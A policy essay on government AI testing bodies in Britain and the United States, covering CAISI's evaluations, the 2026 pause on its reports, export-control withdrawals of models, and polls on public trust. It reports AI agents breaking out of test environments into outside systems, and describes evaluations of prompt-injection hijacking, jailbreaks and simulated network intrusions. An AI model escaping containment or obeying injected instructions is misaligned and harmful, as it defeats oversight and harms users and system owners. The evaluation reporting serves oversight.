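At the conference Narayan also said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. The minister argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading language model there. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said this overstated English law. Developers who train a model on other people's work without permission risk being sued by the owners, but that is not a ban. Narayan's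 argument also failed to address the main danger, since AI agents from American companies had already broken into government systems in several countries. The claim suited a minister who did not want to legislate, so readers had good reason to discount it even without a lawyer's assessment.

In the October speech, Narayan compared the institute with Britain's first factory inspectors. Four of them began work in 1833, after earlier laws to protect child workers had failed because the state could not enforce them. Narayan rightly concluded that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws. But Parliament gave those inspectors the right to enter mills, while the institute depends on companies to grant it access.

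A right to obtain models would make the institute less dependent on companies, but ministers would still decide what happened to its advice. Arm's-length status would give it some distance from ministers without stopping companies from refusing to share their models. Neither change alone would give it the Food Standards Agency's power to publish its advice. A British law might not have helped much in September either, because the companies' own government had asked them to withhold the models, and a company facing conflicting demands would probably obey Washington.

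Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead want the institute to help build up British firms that test and certify AI, an industry the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The institute already gives away Inspect, its software for testing models, and could help set the standards that such firms must meet to win public contracts. They acknowledge that ministers would have to widen its mandate, and they advise against putting it in charge of spreading AI through the public sector. Their plan would still give the institute an industry to promote. Testing firms do better when more organisations use AI, and also when those organisations are nervous about it, so readers of the institute's reports would have to allow for a new incentive to play down AI's risks and another to exaggerate them.

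## The United States: AI testing inside the Commerce Department

A small testing centre in the Commerce Department is one of the American agencies that review advanced AI models before release. The department's main job is to help American companies grow and sell abroad. The centre has published detailed, critical reports on Chinese AI models, but its findings about American ones are much harder to obtain.

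### Three names in three years

President Joe Biden's administration set up the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards but doesn't regulate companies. Like its British counterpart, the institute tested models by agreement with their developers. In February 2025, a month after President Trump returned to office, there were fears of layoffs. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy told Fortune (2025) that the cuts would save very little money and deprive the country of its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks.

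The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it new duties. Lutnick said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. In the next sentence, he promised that AI systems would remain secure by national security standards. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, called this language somewhat contradictory.

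The charter in the same statement kept a serious testing role. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. But it would also be industry's main point of contact in the government, help ensure American dominance of international AI standards, and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The two parts of this dual mandate could conflict. If CAISI found that an American model gave useful help to someone building a weapon, European regulators would want to see the evidence, but CAISI would also be responsible for opposing burdensome regulation from them.

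By October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general, according to an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Researchers usually reserve the term for AI that far exceeds human abilities. The centre has adopted the president's usage, and its latest draft guidance is about "SI-driven uplift", the extra help that AI gives people with a task. The change could make a future warning harder to communicate, because an official who needs to tell the public that superintelligence in the older sense is close will need another word for it.

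### A seller's report on a rival's product

The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, directed the Commerce Department to help sell American AI abroad by gathering packages of American chips, models and software for foreign buyers. The department later let companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia buy advanced Nvidia chips, and said these approvals would promote "continued American AI dominance". The plan also directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, which are the main alternative for many of the same buyers.

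The first evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, appeared on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 sets of test questions and tasks. One test concerned hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to divert the agent from its user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the attacker's instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards), the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

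Lutnick drew a broader conclusion in the press release, saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The only foreign models tested came from one Chinese company, so the results couldn't support a claim about foreign AI in general.

CAISI's warnings about Chinese models deserve less belief than its warnings about American ones, because it has an interest in promoting American AI. Suppose a health ministry choosing an AI supplier thinks there is a 20% chance that a Chinese model is seriously unsafe. If it believes that CAISI would warn about 90% of unsafe Chinese models and 50% of acceptable ones, a warning should raise that figure only to 31%. If it instead believes that CAISI would warn about just 10% of acceptable models, the figure should rise to 69%. So the ministry needs a way to judge how often CAISI issues false warnings.

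The jailbreaking result is easy to check, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and repeat the test. If the 94% figure were false, the error would soon have damaged NIST's reputation, which depends on careful measurement. The ministry can therefore take the figure seriously while ignoring Lutnick's summary of it. It should be more careful about what CAISI chose to measure. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, but its key findings include no matching test for narratives that favour the American government.

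CAISI's later reports give better reason to trust it, because they contain findings that the Commerce Department can't have wanted. In 2025 the centre found that one American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. But on 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests.

| Report | Model | Finding that helps American sellers | Finding that helps the rival |
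|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | 12 times as likely to obey hijackers | Downloads up nearly 1,000% since January |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind leading American models | Cheaper on five of seven tests |
| 17 July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Blocks fewer sensitive questions about biology | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
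| 23 July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Far behind leading American models at cyberattacks | Ahead of GLM-5.2 on the same tests |

The estimate that V4 Pro was eight months behind depends heavily on tests that outsiders can't fully repeat. CAISI's scores cover nine tests. On six of them, V4 Pro averaged 88% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 averaged 87%. On the other three, V4 Pro averaged 41% and Opus 4.6 averaged 56%. CAISI built two of those three, and the owner of the third keeps most of its questions private.

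Private tests are useful because a developer can train a model on published questions, which inflates its score. CAISI also committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. A sceptical reader would still want a second opinion on the eight-month figure from an evaluator with no role in promoting American industry.

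Such opinions exist for GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. The British institute similarly estimated a lag of four to seven months. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found the Chinese model level with leading American ones at investigating attacks and finding software flaws. CAISI tested different skills, so the results could all be right. None of them suggests that CAISI invented the American lead, though it may have tested the skills where that lead was widest.

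### What the centre said about American models

Before its first change of name, the institute published unflattering results about American products. In November 2024, it and the British institute reported on their pre-release tests of a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers found that publicly known jailbreaks got past the tested safeguards in most cases. In January 2025, the institute reported that new hijacking attacks, which it had developed with British colleagues, raised the success rate against agents running on the same model from 11% to 81%.

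Since the centre became CAISI, NIST's list of its work has included several evaluations devoted to named Chinese models but none devoted to an American one. The centre does test American models. In 2025 it found two previously unknown weaknesses in a ChatGPT agent, which the public learned about from OpenAI's own account, reported by CyberScoop. OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day. Waiting for a repair before publishing is normal and sensible in computer security. But a company that discloses the weaknesses itself can also choose which ones to disclose, and readers hear mostly about those that have been fixed.

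In May 2026 the centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which gave it more to report on. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) contains the most useful public figures on what American models can do, although it is a report on a Chinese model. In one test, models were told to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most successful American models completed it six and seven times. In another test, with 41 real flaws in the software behind the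 Chrome browser, the best American models gained full control of the target for about 20 of the flaws, and Kimi K3 for none.

The report presents these figures as evidence that Kimi K3 lags. A bank's head of security could equally read them as a warning about American models, but the report doesn't name the models that did so well. The American figures are less alarming than they look, partly because the testers had switched off the companies' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The companies can also police how customers use their models, which nobody can do with an open-weight model like Kimi K3. The weaker model may therefore be the more urgent danger. That is a fair reason to report on it first, but it doesn't justify leaving the American models unnamed.

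### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It called for a voluntary system for companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90 days. The order also directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified tests of how well AI models carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

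The Commerce Department was not one of the three, although CAISI already did this kind of testing. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, noted that the cybersecurity agency had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under the same president.

A week later Amrith Ramkumar reported in the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. One of them was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The instruction to CAISI came as worry grew that criminals or terrorists could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

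Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter dated 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings helped other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. A promoter of AI can make this argument for openness, but it supports publishing reports on Chinese models more strongly than reports on American ones.

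ABC News said in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but the pause was either short or partial. CAISI (2026) released its findings on GLM-5.2 on 17 July, less than six weeks after the Journal's story, and the Kimi K3 report followed within a week. NIST also lists a later item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, along with guidance on responding to AI incidents and the draft on uplift.

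In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to *Khanna Raises Alarm* (2026), a press release from the committee's Democrats. The 2025 report on DeepSeek had emphasized such findings, but the key findings on GLM-5.2 don't mention them. Bias towards American industry can't explain this omission, because the missing results would probably have made a Chinese product look worse.

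Fear of helping attackers poorly explains this record, though it is a respectable reason for secrecy. The reports give scores, not instructions, so an attacker could learn at most which model to use. That information is most dangerous for open-weight models, which CAISI kept publishing on. If attackers were the only concern, one would expect CAISI to publish more about closed American models and less about GLM-5.2.

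Other explanations fit better. Companies that lend the government an unreleased model have trade secrets to protect, and may insist on confidentiality before sharing it. The action plan specifically called for public reports on Chinese models. Neither explanation requires anyone to have hidden a danger, but either way, people learn very little about whether an American model is safe when a centre in this position publishes no warning about it.

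### Two models withdrawn

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They came back on 1 July, according to an October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. The analysis argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although the June order disclaims one.

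Export controls are an odd tool for this purpose. They normally stop companies from sending sensitive goods abroad, but American law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Trade press accounts such as *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* describe the order as limiting the two models to citizens. A company that can't check each customer's citizenship has little choice but to switch the model off for everyone.

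The withdrawal worked against the government's own goal in a way that a verbal warning would not. The government had promised American dominance, yet it took a leading American product off the market for 19 days while customers could still download Chinese models. Suppose people initially see a 20% chance that the models were seriously dangerous. If they think such a government would withdraw models in 30% of cases where the danger is serious and 1% of cases where it is not, the withdrawal should raise their estimate to 88%.

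But the government already had a quarrel with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, according to Gizmodo, it had labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". People who think the quarrel made a withdrawal likely in 10% of harmless cases should end up at only 43%. Evidence from the tests would have helped them choose between these readings, but the government didn't publish any.

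Because the action came without reasons, people also didn't know how to respond. A hospital running an older Claude model couldn't tell whether the problem affected its system. When the models returned on 1 July, people couldn't tell whether Anthropic had fixed a fault, officials had decided they had overreacted, or the two sides had made a deal. The CDC's 1999 warning about the rotavirus vaccine, by contrast, named the harm, so parents knew what symptoms to look for.

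### Closer to the White House

The centre had little money and no stable leadership during these months. A former Anthropic researcher became director in April 2026, but the White House fired the researcher within days, according to press reports cited in a letter to Lutnick by Khanna (2026). The next director resigned in July, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as well.

The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. If each employee costs $250,000 in pay and overheads, the budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in January that the centre would benefit from more resources. It also reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican who wants to write the centre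 into law, thought it needed close to $100 million a year.

Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre around April. In October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices.

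Some people welcome this, because a centre close to the president may gain influence and perhaps funding. The argument has some merit, since test results are of little use if nobody with power reads them, and Kratsios had already supported a larger budget. The money had not arrived by November, but Congress sets budgets annually, so it is too early to dismiss the hope for funding.

Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The choice of managers gives them a reason, since Kratsios helps direct the president's campaign for American leadership in AI and Cairncross was among the officials who told the centre to stop publishing. Informality adds to the problem because a spoken instruction to someone who formally works for another department may leave no record for a later inquiry. In the BSE case, the ministry had kept the letters about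 a scientific paper, so the inquiry could show how officials had toned it down.

Moving testers closer to the president could therefore keep the White House better informed while leaving the public less informed. Obernolte's bill might make the centre's existence more secure, which MeriTalk describes as the bill's aim, but a permanent centre could still need permission to publish.

### Self-policing

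In September, after AI agents had broken out of test environments and into outside systems, President Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not said how it will check whether they comply, according to ABC News. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* that companies, Congress and the public could not judge whether the administration's process for testing advanced models before release was rigorous or fair, because the White House had disclosed too little about it. In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the process.

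Secrecy about the review process is harder to defend than secrecy about a test. A list of the flaws that a model can exploit might help a criminal, but a document stating who reviews models, how long reviews take and what happens when reviewers find a danger would not. The document could leave out details that might let a developer prepare a model for the test. It would also help people judge what an approval means, since a model may be released because it passed a demanding examination or because the reviewers ran out of time.

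That September the White House played down the risks and argued that a slowdown would help China, while the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX publicly agreed that the industry needed to slow down. A company's call for restraint goes against its interest in selling more AI, though a leading company might gain from limits that hold back its competitors.

Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees and to let them publish without the companies' editorial control, apart from limited redactions. Nguyen welcomed the promise but noted that companies often pay these evaluators and hire away their staff. If the companies keep their promise, private evaluators will be freer to publish their findings about American models than government testers have been since June.

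## Whom the public believes about AI risk

Americans may soon be able to compare outside evaluators' findings with those of government testers, but polls give only indirect evidence of which they would believe. Pollsters have asked people whether they trust their government in general and whether they trust it to regulate AI. Neither question measures whether people believe what the government says about AI's dangers. A voter may doubt that Congress can write a sensible AI law and still believe government testers who report that a model broke into a simulated network. Another may trust the government to write the law but suspect it of exaggerating the danger to win support for that law.

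General trust is the easiest to measure. Gallup puts median confidence in national governments worldwide at 50%, according to FOX 5 NY's *New poll shows where global confidence in key institutions stands*. Most countries have seen no general decline in confidence in their institutions, but Britain and the United States are among the exceptions.

### Americans on their government and on AI companies

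Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 American adults. The researchers asked how much confidence people had "in the U.S. government to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively" and in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The table shows the share who answered "not too much" or "none". Each party's figure includes independents who lean towards it.

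| Little or no confidence in | August 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government, all adults | 62% | 67% |
| Government, Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| Government, Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| Companies, all adults | 59% | 59% |
| Companies, Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| Companies, Democrats | 59% | 65% |

Joe Biden was president during the first survey and Donald Trump during the second, and Democrats and Republicans swapped positions between the two, much as they did on the CDC. So the question partly measures what people think of whoever is in office. If a testing centre published the same report before and after an election, different people might believe it each time.

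The overall rise of five points came from Americans with no confidence, whose share grew from 21% to 26%, while the share with "not too much" stayed at 41% (Pew Research Center, 2026). Only 5% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence.

Some people lack confidence in a government because they expect it to regulate AI too little, and others because they expect it to regulate too much. Some of the Republicans who lacked confidence in 2024 may have feared heavy regulation under Biden. By early 2026, the more common complaint was that the government had done too little to regulate AI. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 citizens that February and March, 65% held this view, including 53% of Republicans. People who hold it, like worried Canadians, would probably accept an official warning more readily than a reassurance.

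Americans trust AI companies little more than their government. For its *AI Trust Report 2026*, the polling firm Morning Consult asked people whom they trusted to use AI responsibly. AI companies had a net score of −14 (the share who trusted them minus the share who distrusted them), and the federal government scored lower. Only the respondents themselves (+16), their families (+7) and their friends (+5) had positive scores. But the question was about using AI, and someone may trust a company to run its chatbot carefully without trusting what it says about the chatbot's dangers.

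Trust in the leaders of AI companies is also low. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September, found that 74% of American adults had little or no trust in them, including 45% who had none. The figure for the government comes from a different poll with different questions, so the two don't show whether people trust the leaders less than the government.

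There is less evidence on scientists and independent bodies. A 2023 study by the accounting firm KPMG found that people had less confidence in governments than in universities and other institutions to develop, use and govern AI in the public interest, according to ETHOS's *AI in Government* (2025), an article in a journal for Singapore's civil servants. In the September poll by Quinnipiac University, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The question didn't specify whether a government agency, a university, a private testing firm or someone else would set the standards, so the result doesn't show whom people would believe.

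People who trust government more tend to support regulation more. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a representative American survey from 2023 and found that people with more trust in government were more likely to favour slowing or banning advanced AI, while those with more trust in AI companies were less likely to. People who perceived more risk from AI were also more likely to support restrictions, which may be why so many Americans want regulation even though they don't trust the government to regulate well.

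### Differences between countries

In most of the 25 countries covered by Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, people trust their own country to regulate AI effectively more than Americans trust theirs. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025 and 3,605 Americans in March. In India 89% trusted their own country, as did 74% in Indonesia and 72% in Israel, but only 22% did in Greece. Americans were split, with 44% trusting their country and 47% not.

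That 44% is much higher than the 25% of Americans who had at least some confidence in their government eleven months later. Trust may have fallen in between, but the wording also changed from the country to its government. Some people may have thought of states, courts or universities when asked about the country, and of the president when asked about the government.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of AI statistics, reports that 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. That was the lowest share among the countries compared, which averaged 54%. Greece's result in the other survey was lower, so whether America ranks last depends on which countries and questions a pollster chooses.

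Stanford HAI describes Southeast Asian countries as the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. Among individuals, the Pew Research Center found that people who were enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it. The people who use AI most may therefore be the most receptive to a government that promotes it. This helps if the government has to warn them, but they may also accept its reassurances without asking for evidence.

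The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in Britain in late 2024, and 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. This shows support for regulation, but not whether people have confidence in the ministers who would write it.

Foreign governments also have to overcome limited trust when they warn about AI risk. Across the 25 countries in 2025, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. The same organisation ran a larger survey of more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026. In the seven middle-income countries where researchers asked this question, the order was reversed, with medians of 43% for China, 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU, according to The News International's *Do people trust China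 more than the US on AI?* (2026). Because these seven are a different and much smaller group of countries, the figures don't show that trust in the EU fell within a year.

People's trust in a country or bloc to regulate AI largely tracks their general opinion of it, as Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* also finds. This matters for CAISI's reports on Chinese models, which are partly meant to influence foreign buyers. In Malaysia and Pakistan, where more people trust China than the United States on AI, many may dismiss an American warning without reading the test results.

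Comparisons between countries should improve soon. According to *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho), Gallup is asking about AI in more than 140 countries in 2026 because no standardised worldwide figures existed. Its partner, Microsoft, sells AI and so has an interest in the results, which makes the wording of the questions worth checking, as it would be in a government's own survey.

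### After the incidents of 2026

American opinion on AI had hardly changed for three years before the news in the summer of 2026 that AI agents had broken into outside systems. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 3,488 adults in late June, 52% said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, the same share as in the summer of 2023. Most of the increase in concern had come in the first half of 2023, when the share rose from 38% as ChatGPT became widely known.

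Opinion seems to have changed little after the incidents too. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which the university called little changed from March. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast. The figure in February was 63%, but the two aren't strictly comparable because the February survey let people answer "not sure", and 16% did.

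Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows a larger change, but over a longer period. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%, and the share who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%. Among adults under 30, trust in businesses fell from 30% to 20%. A comparison of two years can't show whether the incidents contributed to these changes.

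Many people may not have heard of the incidents, or may have expected something like them. The incidents may also have changed how much people believe official statements about AI without changing their general opinion of AI, and none of these questions would have detected that.

The September poll shows that people can agree with a message while distrusting the messenger. In the month when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Those groups total 77%, and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, so at least 51% must have both wanted a stop or slowdown and distrusted the leaders. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it.

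These people may have learned nothing from the companies' leaders, because most Americans already thought in February that AI was advancing too quickly. Officials could make a similar mistake by crediting their own warnings for public concern. If a minister warns of a danger and a poll then finds that 70% of people are worried about it, all of them may have been worried before the warning.

Americans consider the safety half of a dual mandate more important than the promotion half. In the October poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting technological innovation. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

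### Benefits, risks and trust in a British experiment

An experiment can show how a message affects the people who hear it, which polls can't. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested descriptions of AI in public services on 1,198 people in Britain. Each participant read three scenarios, on taxes, welfare benefits and bail, each in one of five versions chosen at random. One version described officials doing the work as they do now, and another described AI doing it and the benefits this would bring.

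The other three versions gave the same benefits and added a risk. Participants read that the state could become dependent on AI and lose its own skills, that people might be unable to challenge AI's decisions, or that nobody could see how AI reached its decisions. They then said how much they trusted the government to act in citizens' best interests and to make quick and good decisions.

Reading only about AI's benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, a moderate effect of about a third of a standard deviation. But it also made people feel that they were losing control over important decisions. On a scale from 1 to 7, this feeling averaged 4.14 among participants who read about human officials, 4.50 among those who read only about AI's benefits, and about 5.4 among those who read about the benefits and any one of the three risks. Participants who read about a risk also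 trusted the government less than those who read about human officials.

Of participants who read about human officials, 45% wanted the state to use more AI, compared with only 23% of those who read about AI's benefits. Wuttke and colleagues think the scenario had largely satisfied people's wish for more AI. The growing sense of lost control could also explain some of the difference. In either case, praising AI raised trust in the government but halved the demand for more AI, which might disappoint a ministry with an adoption target. When participants also read about a risk, between 66% and 71% wanted less AI.

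These results seem to conflict with the vaccine experiment by Petersen and colleagues, in which openness about bad news raised trust in health authorities. The results probably differ because participants were judging different things. In the vaccine experiment, they read a health authority's own message and could credit it for admitting a drawback. The British participants read about a government that was handing decisions to a system nobody could properly check. They had good reason to trust it less, and the text included no official whose frankness they could credit. The British experiment supports officials' fear that talking about risks reduces support for AI, but it can't show what happens to a government that raises those risks itself.

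Wuttke and colleagues varied what participants read about AI but not who was speaking. Neither their experiment nor these polls tested how people respond to an AI warning from a body they know promotes AI. The experiments from the 1960s and 1970s suggest that such a body would gain credibility by warning people and lose it by reassuring them, but the speakers in those experiments were lawyers and criminals rather than government ministries.

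A direct test would need about 1,560 people, less than a third of the sample in the American survey of February 2026. Researchers could describe the same AI model to four groups, as either dangerous or safe, and attribute the finding to either a ministry with an adoption target or an independent institute. With about 390 people in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if 50% of one group and 60% of another believed the message. A fifth group could read the ministry's warning without any mention of its target, which would show how many people think of a ministry's interests unprompted.

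### Trusting a source and following its advice

Even a good test of belief would not show what people do next. In an international poll that the technology news site TNW reported in 2026, most people who said they distrusted American AI models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway. Similarly, the Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, although 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society, but younger adults also use it most.

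People who worry about AI can have sensible reasons to use it. Someone may think AI is bad for society and still find that a chatbot saves them an hour a day, or may have an employer who requires them to use one. A government therefore can't count on worried people to stop using a tool when officials warn against it.

People may also follow a warning they only half believe if doing so takes little effort. Suppose a customer considering Narayan's advice to open a second bank account values the trouble of opening one at £20, and being locked out of their only account during a cyberattack would cost them £500. The second account is worthwhile if the chance of being locked out is above 4%, so even a customer who thinks the minister is probably exaggerating might open one. A hospital would need to be much more confident in a warning before it withdrew a useful diagnostic tool.

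A general question about trust does not distinguish between the customer and the hospital. Researchers would learn more about whether people act on official warnings by counting how many customers opened a second account after Narayan's advice, or how many firms changed how they run AI agents after the National Cyber Security Centre's August guidance.

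## Ways to separate the promoting and warning roles

Governments rarely wait for research of that kind before they reorganise an agency. After the Fukushima accident and the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, the standard advice was to break up the regulator in charge, as Carrigan and Poole (2015) recount in *Structuring Regulators*, a review of how an agency's design affects its work.

Structural separation means giving promotion and warning to different bodies, with different heads, budgets or lines of reporting. The degree of separation varies, and the table starts with the arrangement that keeps the warning role closest to the promoter.

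| Design | Who appoints its leaders | Who pays | Can it publish without permission? | What it helps most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected unit in the promoting department | The department or its minister | The department | Rarely | Finding out |
| Separate agency under another minister | That minister or the head of government | That minister's budget | Sometimes | Telling the public |
| Regulator answering to the legislature | The government, often for fixed terms | The legislature or industry fees | Often, if the law says so | Telling and being believed |
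| Investigator that neither promotes nor regulates | The government, with the legislature's consent | The legislature | Yes | Telling and being believed |
| International scientific panel | Many governments together | Governments' contributions | Yes | Being believed abroad |

### A protected unit

A minister can separate testers from the officials who promote the technology while keeping both in the same department, by giving the testers their own director and budget. Carrigan and Poole describe some less obvious barriers, such as offices in different cities, staff from different professions and separate computer systems. These barriers have a drawback, because people who rarely meet share less information. The testers can still draw on the department's money and contacts, which helps them find out about dangers. This arrangement does less to persuade outsiders, because one minister remains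 in charge of both groups.

The European AI Office is the most powerful unit of this kind. It belongs to the European Commission's department for digital policy and enforces the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2026 the act has allowed the Commission to demand documents from a developer, test a model itself and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The British institute, by contrast, has to ask developers for access to their models.

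The Commission also wants Europeans to use more AI. In October 2025 it launched Apply AI, a strategy with about €1 billion to speed up adoption in industry and public services. The AI Office helps carry out the strategy. The Commission chooses the office's head, and the EU budget funds its work. Because the Commission hopes Europe will produce leading AI companies, an order against a French model would be stronger evidence of danger than the same order against an American one.

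The AI Act provides an outside check on the EU's AI Office. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a model that they suspect of posing a serious risk across the EU. But the Commission selects the scientists, and their alerts don't go to the public. By contrast, the EU's food safety scientists publish their opinions, so readers can see when the Commission departs from them.

### Separate agencies and the 737 MAX

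An agency under another minister, like Japan's present nuclear regulator, can speak somewhat more freely because the promoting minister can no longer edit its reports. It may still depend on the industry for much of its information, and removing a duty to promote the industry doesn't change that. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States, is the clearest example of this continued dependence.

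In 1958 Congress gave the FAA a dual mandate to promote aviation and regulate its safety. In May 1996 a fire brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and critics blamed the agency's double role. Congress removed the duty to promote that October, according to Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*. That section of the new law was titled "Elimination of dual mandate", but the title overstated the change. The members who negotiated the text said they did not intend to change how the FAA worked, only to address a public perception of conflict. The law also still directed the agency to encourage the development of civil aeronautics.

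Congress also considered a bigger change, taking the FAA out of the Department of Transportation. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure recommended this in *Federal Aviation Administration Revitalization Act of 1995* (1996), and the House passed the bill. The Senate preferred to give the agency more autonomy inside the department, and the FAA stayed there. The president appoints the FAA's head to a five-year term, with the Senate's consent.

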